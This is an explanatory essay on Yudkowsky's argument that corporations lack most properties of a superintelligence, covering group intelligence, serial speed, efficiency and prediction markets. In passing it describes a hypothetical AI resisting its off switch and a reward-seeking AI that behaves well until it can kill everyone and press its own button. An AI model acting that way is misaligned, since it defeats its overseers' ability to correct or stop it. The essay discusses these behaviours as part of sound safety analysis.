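# Yudkowsky's argument that corporations are not superintelligences

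## The claim that corporations are already superintelligences, and how Yudkowsky answers it

A superintelligence is a mind or system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The word usually refers to a future AI, but some writers hold that large corporations are already superintelligences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded to this claim in a short article from about 2016. He went through the abilities that would make a superintelligent AI dangerous and asked which of them a corporation has. He concluded that a corporation gains a great deal on work that can be divided among many people, but little or nothing on other work.

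The claim he was answering has some merit. Boeing designs better airliners than any one of its engineers could. A big company plans years ahead, reasons about law, markets and public opinion, and acts to pursue its goal, which is roughly profit. Pursuing profit often serves human welfare, but tobacco companies made a great deal of money from a product that killed their customers. So the world already contains agents that outperform individual people and do not share humanity's goals. In AI safety terms, a corporation would then be a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with what humans want.

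People who accept this draw three conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Some say that corporations are the real danger and that worry about future machines is misplaced. Others expect superintelligent AI to be no worse than corporations have been. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but also much good, and says that life with sentient machines will probably be very different from the usual nightmare. The third conclusion is that, because governments, courts and competitors have kept companies more or less under control, the methods that work on companies may teach us something about controlling AI. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, comes close to this view. He rates the risk of a robot takeover as very small, but he treats corporations as artificial agents already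 living among humans and looks for the rights and responsibilities that would make them behave well.

Much of the early argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. In a post there titled *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), Goetz (2011) asked readers to imagine an AI that used humans as its components, then told them that they probably belonged to one already. He thought the design was poor, because corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. But he was interested that corporations seem to acquire values like ours, such as loyalty, status and independence, and he took this as a hint about the values that other AIs would start with. To the objection that companies want human things because they consist of humans, he replied that IBM wants money for itself, not a husband for Frieda or more money for Joe. In the comments, he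 admitted that he had chosen the term UFAI more for its emotional impact than for its accuracy.

A year later, Benthall (2012) made the case more carefully in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. He counted an organization's computers as part of it, and observed that organizations have preferences and a great deal of power to act on them. He also reported an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, that an organization may beat the median human at digging oil wells, but none beats humans at everything from proving theorems to composing novels. Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an entity's own goals should count. That standard is much easier to meet. A chess program has every skill relevant to winning at chess, but nobody fears it, because it can do nothing else. The worry about superintelligence has always concerned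 the range of an entity's abilities as well as their level, and on that point Muehlhauser had the stronger argument.

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (Maly, 2013) responds to a thought experiment about an AI that wants humans to press a reward button. The AI behaves well until it is strong enough to kill everyone and press the button itself. Maly wondered whether profit-seeking firms had followed the same path, serving people as long as that was profitable and then reshaping the planet once they could. He called these thoughts hasty and attached "about a million caveats" to them. The best-known version of the claim is probably *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published on BuzzFeed News. It describes corporations as machines that lack insight into their own conduct. It also provoked the sharpest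 reply, which the last part of this section covers.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

Part of the disagreement is over what "superintelligence" means. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind might exceed ours, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarize. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding more minds or organizing them better improves it. A quality superintelligence thinks thoughts that humans in practice cannot, just as humans think thoughts that other animals cannot.

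Corporations come closest to the collective kind. They do best on tasks that many workers can split up and do at the same time. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places. It adds that Bostrom kept the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group, so the term fits companies only loosely. Companies don't qualify as either of the other two kinds. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did.

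Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could in time build the others, so all three have the same indirect reach, even though each excels directly at different tasks. A reader replying to AISafety.info went further and suggested that a crowd of ordinary minds, if organized cleverly enough, might imitate a single deeper or faster mind. Bostrom's scheme doesn't rule that out, but it is a conjecture about organizations that nobody has built yet, and the claim that corporations are already superintelligences is about existing ones.

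### The Arbital article

Yudkowsky published his answer on Arbital, a reference site whose makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. He had written about 250,000 words for the site, mostly on AI alignment, by the time the project ended in 2017. According to the announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), LessWrong's staff later moved the public pages to their own site and included this article in their short list of the best. The surviving copies are undated. "About 2016" is an estimate, but it fits with when the project ended and with the date of a companion piece, Yudkowsky's *Harmless supernova fallacy* (2017).

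Yudkowsky could have rejected the claim by definition alone. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* defines a superintelligence as strictly better than every human at every cognitive problem, and no company comes near that. But the same page contains a warning against arguing over labels, because if a program is building a Dyson sphere (a shell around a star to capture its energy), it hardly matters whether people call it intelligent. The important questions are which abilities a system has and what trouble each one causes.

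Yudkowsky therefore uses the term "advanced agent property" for an ability that makes some safety problem real once an AI has it. His standard example is the off switch. A program will resist being switched off only if it knows that it is a computer, that the switch exists, and that being off would hinder its goals, and if it also chooses its actions by their expected consequences. A program that has this knowledge and chooses this way gives its designers a shutdown problem, whatever its architecture or test scores.

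In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky goes through these properties and asks which of them fully apply to corporations. The table gives his answers.

| Property | What it means | Does a corporation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | It can learn new domains and reason across them | Yes, because its people can |
| Strategic awareness | It grasps the wider world and its own place there | Yes |
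| Modelling and deceiving people | It understands human minds well enough to mislead them | Yes |
| Skill at parallel tasks | Performance on work that many people can share | Strongly superhuman |
| Skill at other tasks | Performance on work that does not divide well | From below human to high human level |
| Speed | How fast its basic thinking runs | No advantage over its own members |
| Epistemic efficiency | Outsiders cannot predict which way its estimates will err | No, except perhaps in narrow areas at a very few firms |
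| Instrumental efficiency | Outsiders cannot think of a better strategy for its goals | No |
| Cognitive uncontainability | Humans cannot imagine or search through all it might do | Not in general |
| Self-improvement | It works on its own basic ways of thinking | Little interest, and little ability |

The plain "yes" answers all have the same cause, which is that a company consists of people and so can do most of what people can do, including lie. The later "no" answers have largely the same cause, since humans do all of a company's thinking and it will therefore seldom surprise humans as a class. A company clearly outperforms an individual only on work that can be done in parallel. Elsewhere on the site, Arbital summarizes the article in one line that shows the purpose of the comparison, which is to argue that corporations have relatively few of the properties that would let one mistake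 in aligning them kill everybody at once.

### The fallacies Yudkowsky names

Yudkowsky also accuses people who use the analogy of several errors in reasoning. All but one of these charges apply only to the extent that the differences between a company and a machine, both those in the table and others he lists, matter to the question at hand. Someone who rejects the verdicts can dismiss most of these charges.

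The exception comes at the start of the article, where Yudkowsky explains why he uses a list. The continuum fallacy is the belief that two things cannot really differ if a smooth run of cases connects them. Temperature rises continuously from a kitchen oven to a supernova, but oven gloves are still no use against the supernova. A corporation may well lie somewhere between one clever person and a superintelligence, but that doesn't mean it has crossed any particular threshold, so he checks the thresholds one at a time.

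The noncentral fallacy applies a word to an atypical case and leads people to think of a typical one. For example, a candidate who calls her jaywalking opponent "a known lawbreaker" is telling the truth, but she is counting on voters to picture a burglar. "Corporations are superintelligences!" can work in the same way. It can make companies seem as menacing as an all-powerful machine, or make such a machine seem as familiar as a supermarket chain.

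In reference class tennis, each side keeps answering the other with a class of past cases that yields the forecast it wants. Classing future AI with large organizations, for example, yields a mild forecast. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky says that if he had to play, he would class self-improving AI with the divide between life and nonlife and the divide between evolutionary and human design, and would expect forecasts of business as usual to look foolish. He offers this class to show how little the game settles, and it does show that, though two cases are a small sample.

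In Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy*, Yudkowsky collects a family of bad arguments, one of which is "Precedented, therefore harmless." The example is that hydrogen bombs already release enormous heat by fusing light elements, and society has managed to regulate them, so it can manage supernovas too. This is his answer to people who expect superintelligent AI to be no worse than corporations. They can infer little about the larger thing from having survived a smaller one of roughly the same sort.

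Yudkowsky accuses people who call corporations the real danger of derailing the discussion. He allows that they may say so once they have argued that superintelligence is harmless or too improbable to bother with, but otherwise, he says, they have only changed the subject. He had made the complaint years earlier in a comment under Goetz's post, where he accused people "of a certain political bent" of diverting effort from a neglected catastrophic risk to a cause that already had millions behind it. He also found it odd that they never called governments or religions superintelligences. Another reader replied that such people might be attending to what affects their lives, and that the law treats corporations, unlike governments and religions, as persons. The reply has some merit. The charge of derailing concerns how people argue, so they can be guilty of it and still be right about corporations.

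None of this refutes the modest version of the third conclusion, that controlling companies may hold lessons for controlling AI. That claim neither denies that AI is dangerous nor changes the subject. The hydrogen bomb example counts only against the stronger claim that the controls that work for companies will also be enough for AI. A reader's comment on Arbital's list of properties gives another reason to keep the modest version. The reader objected that Yudkowsky switches between describing extremely powerful agents and describing a situation where the main difficulties come from systems that beat humans at some tasks and lose to them at others. The table above describes corporations as something very like the second kind of system, though they are not a model for the first.

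### Chiang, Alexander and what a resemblance proves

Chiang's essay begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries, redesigns itself to pick more, and ends up covering the Earth's surface with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies already behave like this, since they pursue exponential growth and monopoly and try to destroy their competitors. He gives the example of Uber, which was short of drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. He thinks such companies lack insight, which he describes as the capacity to step back and ask whether the present course is a good idea. The people in charge of them have this capacity, but he says capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that when Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence, it imagines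 unrestrained capitalism, and so is afraid of something that resembles itself.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander 2018). He agrees that companies resemble future AIs, because both are optimizers, systems that push hard toward one goal. Facebook, for example, can "know" that people enjoy meeting their friends offline without having any incentive to act on it. But he rejects treating the resemblance as evidence. Stars resemble fusion power plants in their actual mechanism, and no one concludes from this that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. He adds that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them, and offers a few mock examples, such as the idea that Watson and Crick imagined a molecule with two intertwined strands because they worked closely as a pair. He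 also thinks the history is wrong, because the worry about AI came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and the Silicon Valley billionaires took it up later.

Several of Alexander's own readers thought he had missed Chiang's point. One, komponisto, held that Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous, which doesn't imply that AI is safe. Another, yodelyak, argued that amoral companies chasing money are the most likely to build a runaway AI, and that a less ruthless economy might build a better one. Two days after Chiang's essay appeared, Salon (2017) had similarly described it as a warning that predatory capitalism might destroy life on Earth.

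The defence is half right, because most of Chiang's examples and all of his recommendations concern companies, and the headline under which Alexander cites the essay, "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism", is blunter than anything in the text. But Chiang also writes that the sincerity of the fears about AI "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and attributes them to technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. That is a claim about AI as well as about capitalism, and it is hard to reconcile with his own account of companies. He says he used to find it odd that an AI could solve problems no human could and yet never question its own course, until he realized that corporations already behave this way. If a firm full of people capable of insight can carry on because nothing rewards them for stopping, a machine might also understand what humans would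 prefer and carry on anyway.

When a reader pointed out that Alexander had not directly addressed how likely dangerous AI is, he said he would do so if Chiang ever argued about it directly. Chiang later did. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes a magazine essay in which he examines the assumptions behind an "intelligence explosion", where programs design ever better versions of themselves, and finds the idea less plausible the closer he looks. That argument is about machines, and whether it is right does not depend on the existence of corporations.

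## What is gained by combining many minds: skill and speed

Yudkowsky contrasts designing airliners, as Boeing does, with playing the board game Go to argue that companies are strongly superhuman at some work and roughly human at the rest. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it would have played little better than its best player, and the world champion would have beaten it. No Go program could match a professional at that time, so the company could not have solved the problem by buying one.

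Once engineers designing an airliner have agreed on weights, dimensions and connections, one group can work on the wings while others work on the engines and the electronics. Part of the company's advantage is the amount of work it can do. An engineer who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years puts in 80,000 hours, and 5,000 engineers work that many hours in two eight-hour days. The rest comes from specialization. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, describes the result as intelligence that is superhumanly broad but not superhumanly high. The team is good at more things than any one person could be, but at each of them it is only about as good as its expert.

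The work of playing Go can't be divided in this way, because a stone in one corner can change the value of a move in another, so somebody has to judge the whole board. The company could hold trials to find its strongest player, or hire the world champion, but it would play at that person's level.

Yudkowsky's comparison is about what people gain by pooling their own thinking, so a company doesn't get past this limit by building a machine that outperforms people. Google's DeepMind built such a machine, AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. Many people could share some of the work of building the program, which isn't possible with playing Go, but the superhuman play came from the machine.

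### Champions against crowds

Yudkowsky's real-life example is a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the leading player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each of their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

Kasparov's game against the World was closer than the result suggests. He wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game, and later computer analysis showed that the position was still a draw after the World's 50th move. The World was more organized than a crowd. Four young experts recommended moves, and from the 10th move to the 50th the voters always followed Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. She kept a tree of analysis that collected everyone's suggestions and refutations, and much stronger players began sending her their ideas.

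In 2025 a crowd of Chess.com users did better, drawing with Magnus Carlsen, the world number one. The game took six weeks and some 508,000 votes, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. They played Freestyle chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces and so makes memorized openings much less useful. The crowd had five coaches, one of them a grandmaster. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* describes a small early edge for Carlsen and solid, accurate play by the World.

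After this game, nobody can use Kasparov's win to show that a champion will always beat a crowd. But the draw fits Yudkowsky's claim quite well, because he expected a group to reach a high human level and go little further. The crowd also nearly blundered on the fifth move, when 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece. That move failed by only about 700 votes. An ordinary phone can now run a chess program stronger than Carlsen, so the draw may be partly due to players who consulted one.

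The crowd did worse in most earlier games. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, and that Carlsen drew a similar game in 2002, when he was 11, and won one in 2014. Anatoly Karpov also beat an internet crowd easily in 1996. In these six games, the crowd drew twice and never won.

### Picking the best of many ideas

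Even when a task cannot be split, everyone can suggest an answer and the group can keep the best one. In Miles's simple model of this, each person's idea gets a random quality score from a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Most ideas therefore score between 80 and 120, and a few score much higher. Miles assumes that the group always recognizes its best idea and uses it.

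With those numbers, the best idea scores about 111 on average for two people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. (Miles gives lower figures aloud, 107, about 125 and about 135, which would fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12.) A thousand people are clearly superhuman by this measure, since one person would have an idea that good only about once in 1,700 tries. But returns diminish quickly. The gain over a single person grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the group's size, and all seven billion people alive when Miles made the video would reach only about 228.

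Miles thinks even this is too optimistic for a company, for two reasons. People's ideas are correlated, because colleagues have similar training and tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognize the best idea, and the skills needed to tell whether a rocket will explode are close to those needed to design one that won't. The table's third column illustrates the first problem by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between any two people's ideas. The fourth illustrates the second by assuming independent ideas but a judge whose ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with the ideas' true quality.

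| People | Miles's assumptions | Correlated ideas | Imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 106 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 132 |

A thousand people with the imperfect judge therefore do about as well as ten people with a perfect one. The voters in Kasparov's game judged imperfectly. On the 54th move, Étienne Bacrot, one of the World's experts, recommended a queen move that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose Krush's suggestion, which lost.

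Miles gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which a commentator at first thought was a mistake. If someone at a company playing Go had suggested that move, the people in charge would almost certainly have rejected it. An idea can be so good that no one in the company recognizes its value, and hiring more similar people won't help.

The model also understates what groups can do, because each person in it has one idea and stops. Real colleagues correct and extend each other's work, as Krush's analysis tree allowed the World to do. Miles's curve is therefore a poor guide to work that accumulates over years, such as science. It describes a single decision better, and Yudkowsky thinks a company's big strategic choices are more like Go than aircraft design.

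### Experiments with small groups

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects several such studies, most of which favour the group. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Much of a group's advantage thus seems to come from members catching one another's errors.

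Other results show that the gain can soon run out. Taylor and Faust (1952) used puzzles like twenty questions and found that groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. Yudkowsky would predict this, since several people can fill in different parts of a grid, while composing one requires fitting every word to the others.

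Woolley and colleagues (2010) found that groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, and that this general ability depended more on how well the members worked together than on how intelligent they were. Bates and Gupta (2017) instead found that members' individual IQs accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Riedl and colleagues (2021), who pooled 22 studies, again found a general group ability that depended mostly on how members collaborated.

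This is weak evidence about companies. Some of the advantage is the effect in Miles's model on a small scale. If each person has a one-in-five chance of solving a puzzle, for example, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four people working separately will solve it. Beating the average individual is also easier than beating the best one, which is the standard Yudkowsky has in mind. And a handful of people solving a puzzle in a laboratory lack a company's departments, managers and years of shared experience, which can help the company or slow it down.

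### Why more people do not think faster

Yudkowsky also says that a company has no basic speed advantage over its members, because "speed does not parallelize". Boeing does finish an airliner much sooner than one engineer would, and Miles reconciles this with Yudkowsky's claim using two terms from computer networking. Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and latency is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. A disk full of data sent by post has high throughput but also high latency, because a lot of data arrives at once, but only after days. A dial-up connection delivers its first data almost immediately but carries little. A company is like the posted disk in having high throughput and high latency.

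A task such as adding up a thousand numbers is parallel because ten people can each add a hundred and then combine their totals. In a serial task, each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding people does little to speed it up. For example, nobody can simulate the hundredth second of a process without knowing how the ninety-ninth ended.

Most real jobs mix the two, and a rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl gives the best speed-up that extra workers can provide. If a fraction p of the job can be split among n workers, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

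1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 90% of a job can be split among workers, ten workers finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it about 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can make it ten times as fast, because the last tenth still takes as long as before. These figures are also optimistic because they leave out the time people spend talking to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a thousand people form almost half a million. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because of this extra communication.

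A company can shorten a large job by dividing it, but Yudkowsky is right that each step in a chain of decisions still takes at least as long as a person needs to think. It usually takes longer, because decisions have to pass through meetings and approvals.

### What a machine might gain

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligent machine to escape these limits in three ways. It could run much faster in serial time, which would shorten even the steps that nobody can split. It could grow as a single large mind with fast internal connections, whereas a company has to link many small minds through speech and writing. As more computing power became available, it could also run more copies of itself, all cooperating perfectly.

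Amdahl's law shows why serial speed matters so much. A machine that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person finishes its thinking in a hundredth of the time, however little of the job can be divided, whereas a thousand people could not speed up the job above even tenfold. But the machine would still have to wait for the outside world. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments or deliveries, even infinitely fast thought would make the project only ten times as fast.

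The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a broader case for copying in an essay on fully automated companies. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes its opening. Patel thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be. Human workers cannot be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved", and he expects companies staffed entirely by AIs to grow and coordinate in ways that human companies can't. (To distil a model is to train another one on its outputs.) A company that finds an excellent engineer cannot hire a thousand more of the same person. Copying removes that constraint, but the thousand engineers would still have to divide the work.

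AI agents, programs that plan and act over many steps, now allow a direct test. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so a team could outperform a single agent only by organizing the work better.

Teams did much better than single agents on financial analysis. A single agent succeeded about 35% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63% of the time, an improvement of 81%. One agent could read company filings while another read the news. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. To make one kind of wall, for instance, an agent only has to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. A team split the recipe, inventory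 and crafting among three agents and used up its budget on messages. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

This closely resembles the pattern Yudkowsky describes in companies, even though the workers are machines. The losses seem to come from communication rather than conflicting interests. A single agent can see everything it has done so far, but members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, and some of it is lost. Present-day teams of agents therefore have much the same communication problem as a human office, and their results are only weak evidence about one large mind with fast internal connections. More capable models did better under every form of organization in the study, however, which hints at how such a mind might perform.

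These figures have several limitations. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. But teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could already do a task about 45% of the time, which suggests that better models may need teams less. The budget was also fixed, so the figures don't reflect the main attraction of copies, which is that their owner can pay for more of them. The researchers mainly measured success, so a team got no credit for finishing sooner.

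Larger teams also have to do more work to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built web applications together, and the amount of text each agent had to process fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends studying such limits through research on firms, which also gain from growth up to a point and then lose from it.

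Far larger groups can be useful when the work divides into separate parts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes a project in which thousands of agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents proposed biological mechanisms, which scientists must now test at the ordinary speed of a laboratory. Copies can also check each other's work. According to Scientific American, for one mathematical proof in 2026 OpenAI prompted the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel, a known way to reduce false proofs. Shaw's groups of four benefited from the same kind of checking.

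Mathematics also provides an example of a machine solving a problem that a large human community had not solved. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture concerns waves that come to a focus and implies that extreme focusing can last only briefly.

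Mathematicians had worked on the local smoothing conjecture and related problems for 35 years. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, recounts that three of them proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that two proved the related Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary equation, and a version of the proof that a computer could check was ready the next day.

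The history of human work on the problem supports Yudkowsky, because teams of two or three people made the advances even though many more could have joined in. The machine's speed, wide knowledge and many parallel attempts could each explain its success, so the result doesn't show which of his three advantages matters most. Still, a company can now surpass the best human specialists on a problem that hiring more of them had not solved. OpenAI did so by building a machine to do the thinking, as Google had done with Go.

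## Whether an outsider can improve on a company's beliefs and decisions

The Go and chess examples compare a company with its best member. Yudkowsky also compares it with an outsider, and asks whether the outsider can predict its mistakes. If so, the company lacks what he calls efficiency. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

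An agent's beliefs are epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, and its estimate might be 10% too high. But you could not predict that it would be too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning as you and correct its estimate. This assumes that it can consider every hypothesis you can. If the truth sometimes lay among ideas that only you had thought of, you would sometimes predict better.

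The closest present example is the short-term price of heavily traded shares. Nobody can reliably use public information to predict 10% changes in the share prices of big American companies a month ahead, because anyone who could would buy or sell until the price moved. Prices can still be badly wrong, and they sometimes crash.

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a better strategy for its goals than the one it chooses. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and you think of a plan Y that would make more paperclips. You should then expect it not to follow X, unless Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. It may not follow Y either, since it may have found a plan better than both.

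If a good chess program makes a move that looks like a blunder to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that the move is strong or that the move they expected was bad. Yudkowsky did not think this held for a grandmaster with hours to study the board, who might have found a better move. The same program can therefore be efficient relative to one person and not to another.

### From efficiency to companies

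Yudkowsky argues that companies are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. A human cannot foresee any way to improve on an efficient agent's choices, but people can often name a better course for a company.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about companies by supposing that a company has a plausible goal, such as maximizing its discounted future cash flows. If someone says the company could do 10% better by acting differently, nobody can dismiss this out of hand, whereas they would dismiss a claim to have a secret method for predicting share prices. He adds that economic theory does not predict that companies are instrumentally efficient. If they were, a well-written contract with one would be enough to get the best nuclear plant that any human could imagine.

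Many people who think they could run Boeing better are wrong, and historians who describe a company's "obvious mistakes" know how things turned out. But the argument requires only that some people can reliably see some improvements. Companies can still be efficient relative to most people in their own specialities. A typical passenger, for example, can't predict whether Boeing will overestimate or underestimate the lift of a new wing. But companies are not efficient relative to humans as a whole, including their own staff.

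The final step, from "not efficient" to "not a superintelligence", depends on a strict definition of superintelligence. An Arbital reader sketched a proof of this step. Suppose a superintelligence is better than humans at every task, including predicting its own remaining errors, and corrects every bias it knows about. If a human could predict one of its errors, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it. The proof is sound, but it doesn't apply to a machine that is better than humans at most tasks and worse at a few.

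### Why a known mistake can last for years

A company's share price can be efficient even when the company is badly run. Suppose that its shares would be worth $100 under good management and are worth $80 under the present chief executive, and that traders see a 10% chance that the board will soon replace him. The shares then trade at about $82. A trader who knows that keeping him is a mistake can't profit from knowing it, because the price already reflects it and buying a few shares doesn't change who runs the company. If the board does replace him, the price jumps to $100, which nobody could have predicted even though everybody knew that keeping him was a mistake.

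Yudkowsky says that share prices commonly rise when a company fires its chief executive or corrects some other long-standing error. The evidence on dismissals is less clear than he suggests. In 1988 Jerold Warner, Ross Watts and Karen Wruck studied changes in top management at American companies and found no average effect on the share price. Traders can also take a dismissal as a sign that the company is in worse trouble than they thought, which pushes the price down.

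Takeovers provide better evidence. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz calculated that shareholders of American companies that bought other companies between 1998 and 2001 lost about $240 billion around the announcements. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found in 2008 that a buyer's shares fell by about 0.9% on average if its chief executive was overconfident, and by about 0.1% otherwise. One sign of overconfidence they used was holding company stock options long after a cautious person would have cashed them in. An outsider could therefore use information about the chief executive to help predict which way the company's judgment would err.

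These losses don't all come from bad decisions, because a company that pays with its own shares may also reveal that its managers think those shares are overpriced. The average fall of 0.9% is far smaller than the 10% in Yudkowsky's example. The outsider in these studies is also a whole market of traders, a harder standard to meet than one clever critic.

Yudkowsky goes too far in saying that traders can't profit by correcting a company's mistake. An investor who buys enough shares can replace the management and keep the gain. But takeovers are expensive, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1980 why they often fail. If a bidder offers $95 for shares that will be worth $100 after the takeover, each small shareholder would rather keep their shares and let others sell. Smaller mistakes may last for years, though large ones can still attract a bidder.

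### Prediction markets inside companies

Yudkowsky argues that corporations are not epistemically efficient, with the possible exception of those that have a well-used internal prediction market. In such a market, employees bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a product launches on time and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 65 cents, the traders together put the chance at about 65%, and anyone who thinks that estimate is wrong can try to profit by trading.

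In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied three of the largest such markets, at Google, Ford and Koch Industries (an American maker of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials).

| Company | Who could trade | What they forecast | Reward | Average trades per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All employees | Mainly whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | 48 |
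| Ford | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | Weekly car sales, and focus groups' interest in new features | Lottery for several $100 gift certificates | 10 |
| Koch | 58 chosen employees, of whom 57 took part | Economic indicators, commodity prices and political events | Publicity for the best traders | 220 |

Ford employs experts to forecast its sales so that it can plan production. The market's forecasts had a mean squared error 25% lower than the experts', which makes a typical error about 13% smaller. But the comparison covered only six models over 13 weeks, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if both methods were equally accurate. At Google and Koch, the markets also outperformed the estimates in-house experts gave when setting up the bets. That was an easier test, since a manager asked to divide the possible number of Gmail users into five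 equally likely ranges may not put much work into it.

The markets had biases of their own. Google's traders were too optimistic about the company and overreacted to news. An earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that new employees bet on the optimistic side and that traders were more optimistic on days when Google's shares rose. Ford's traders overrated new features, and the features that divided employees seem never to have attracted enough interest from the focus groups. An outsider who knew about these biases could have predicted which way the prices would be wrong. But the biases in Google's market and Ford's sales market disappeared over time, as experienced traders bet against them and less skilled traders left.

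So even where a company has professional forecasters, employees betting for a gift certificate may be able to improve on their forecasts. One episode at Google suggests that managers can also act on such bets. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its employees had bet heavily against success. An executive joked about the bets at a company meeting, then announced changes to the plan and to the type of candidate sought. Google made the hire that quarter.

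Few other companies have adopted prediction markets. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long promoted them, remarked that the companies in the study discontinued theirs, according to the economics blog Information Transfer Economics (2015). Koch's was still running in 2013. Yudkowsky suggests that the markets don't catch on because their forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a review by the forecasting group Samotsvety, expresses much more confidence that the markets fail to catch on than in any explanation, though it notes that Google had since started a new one.

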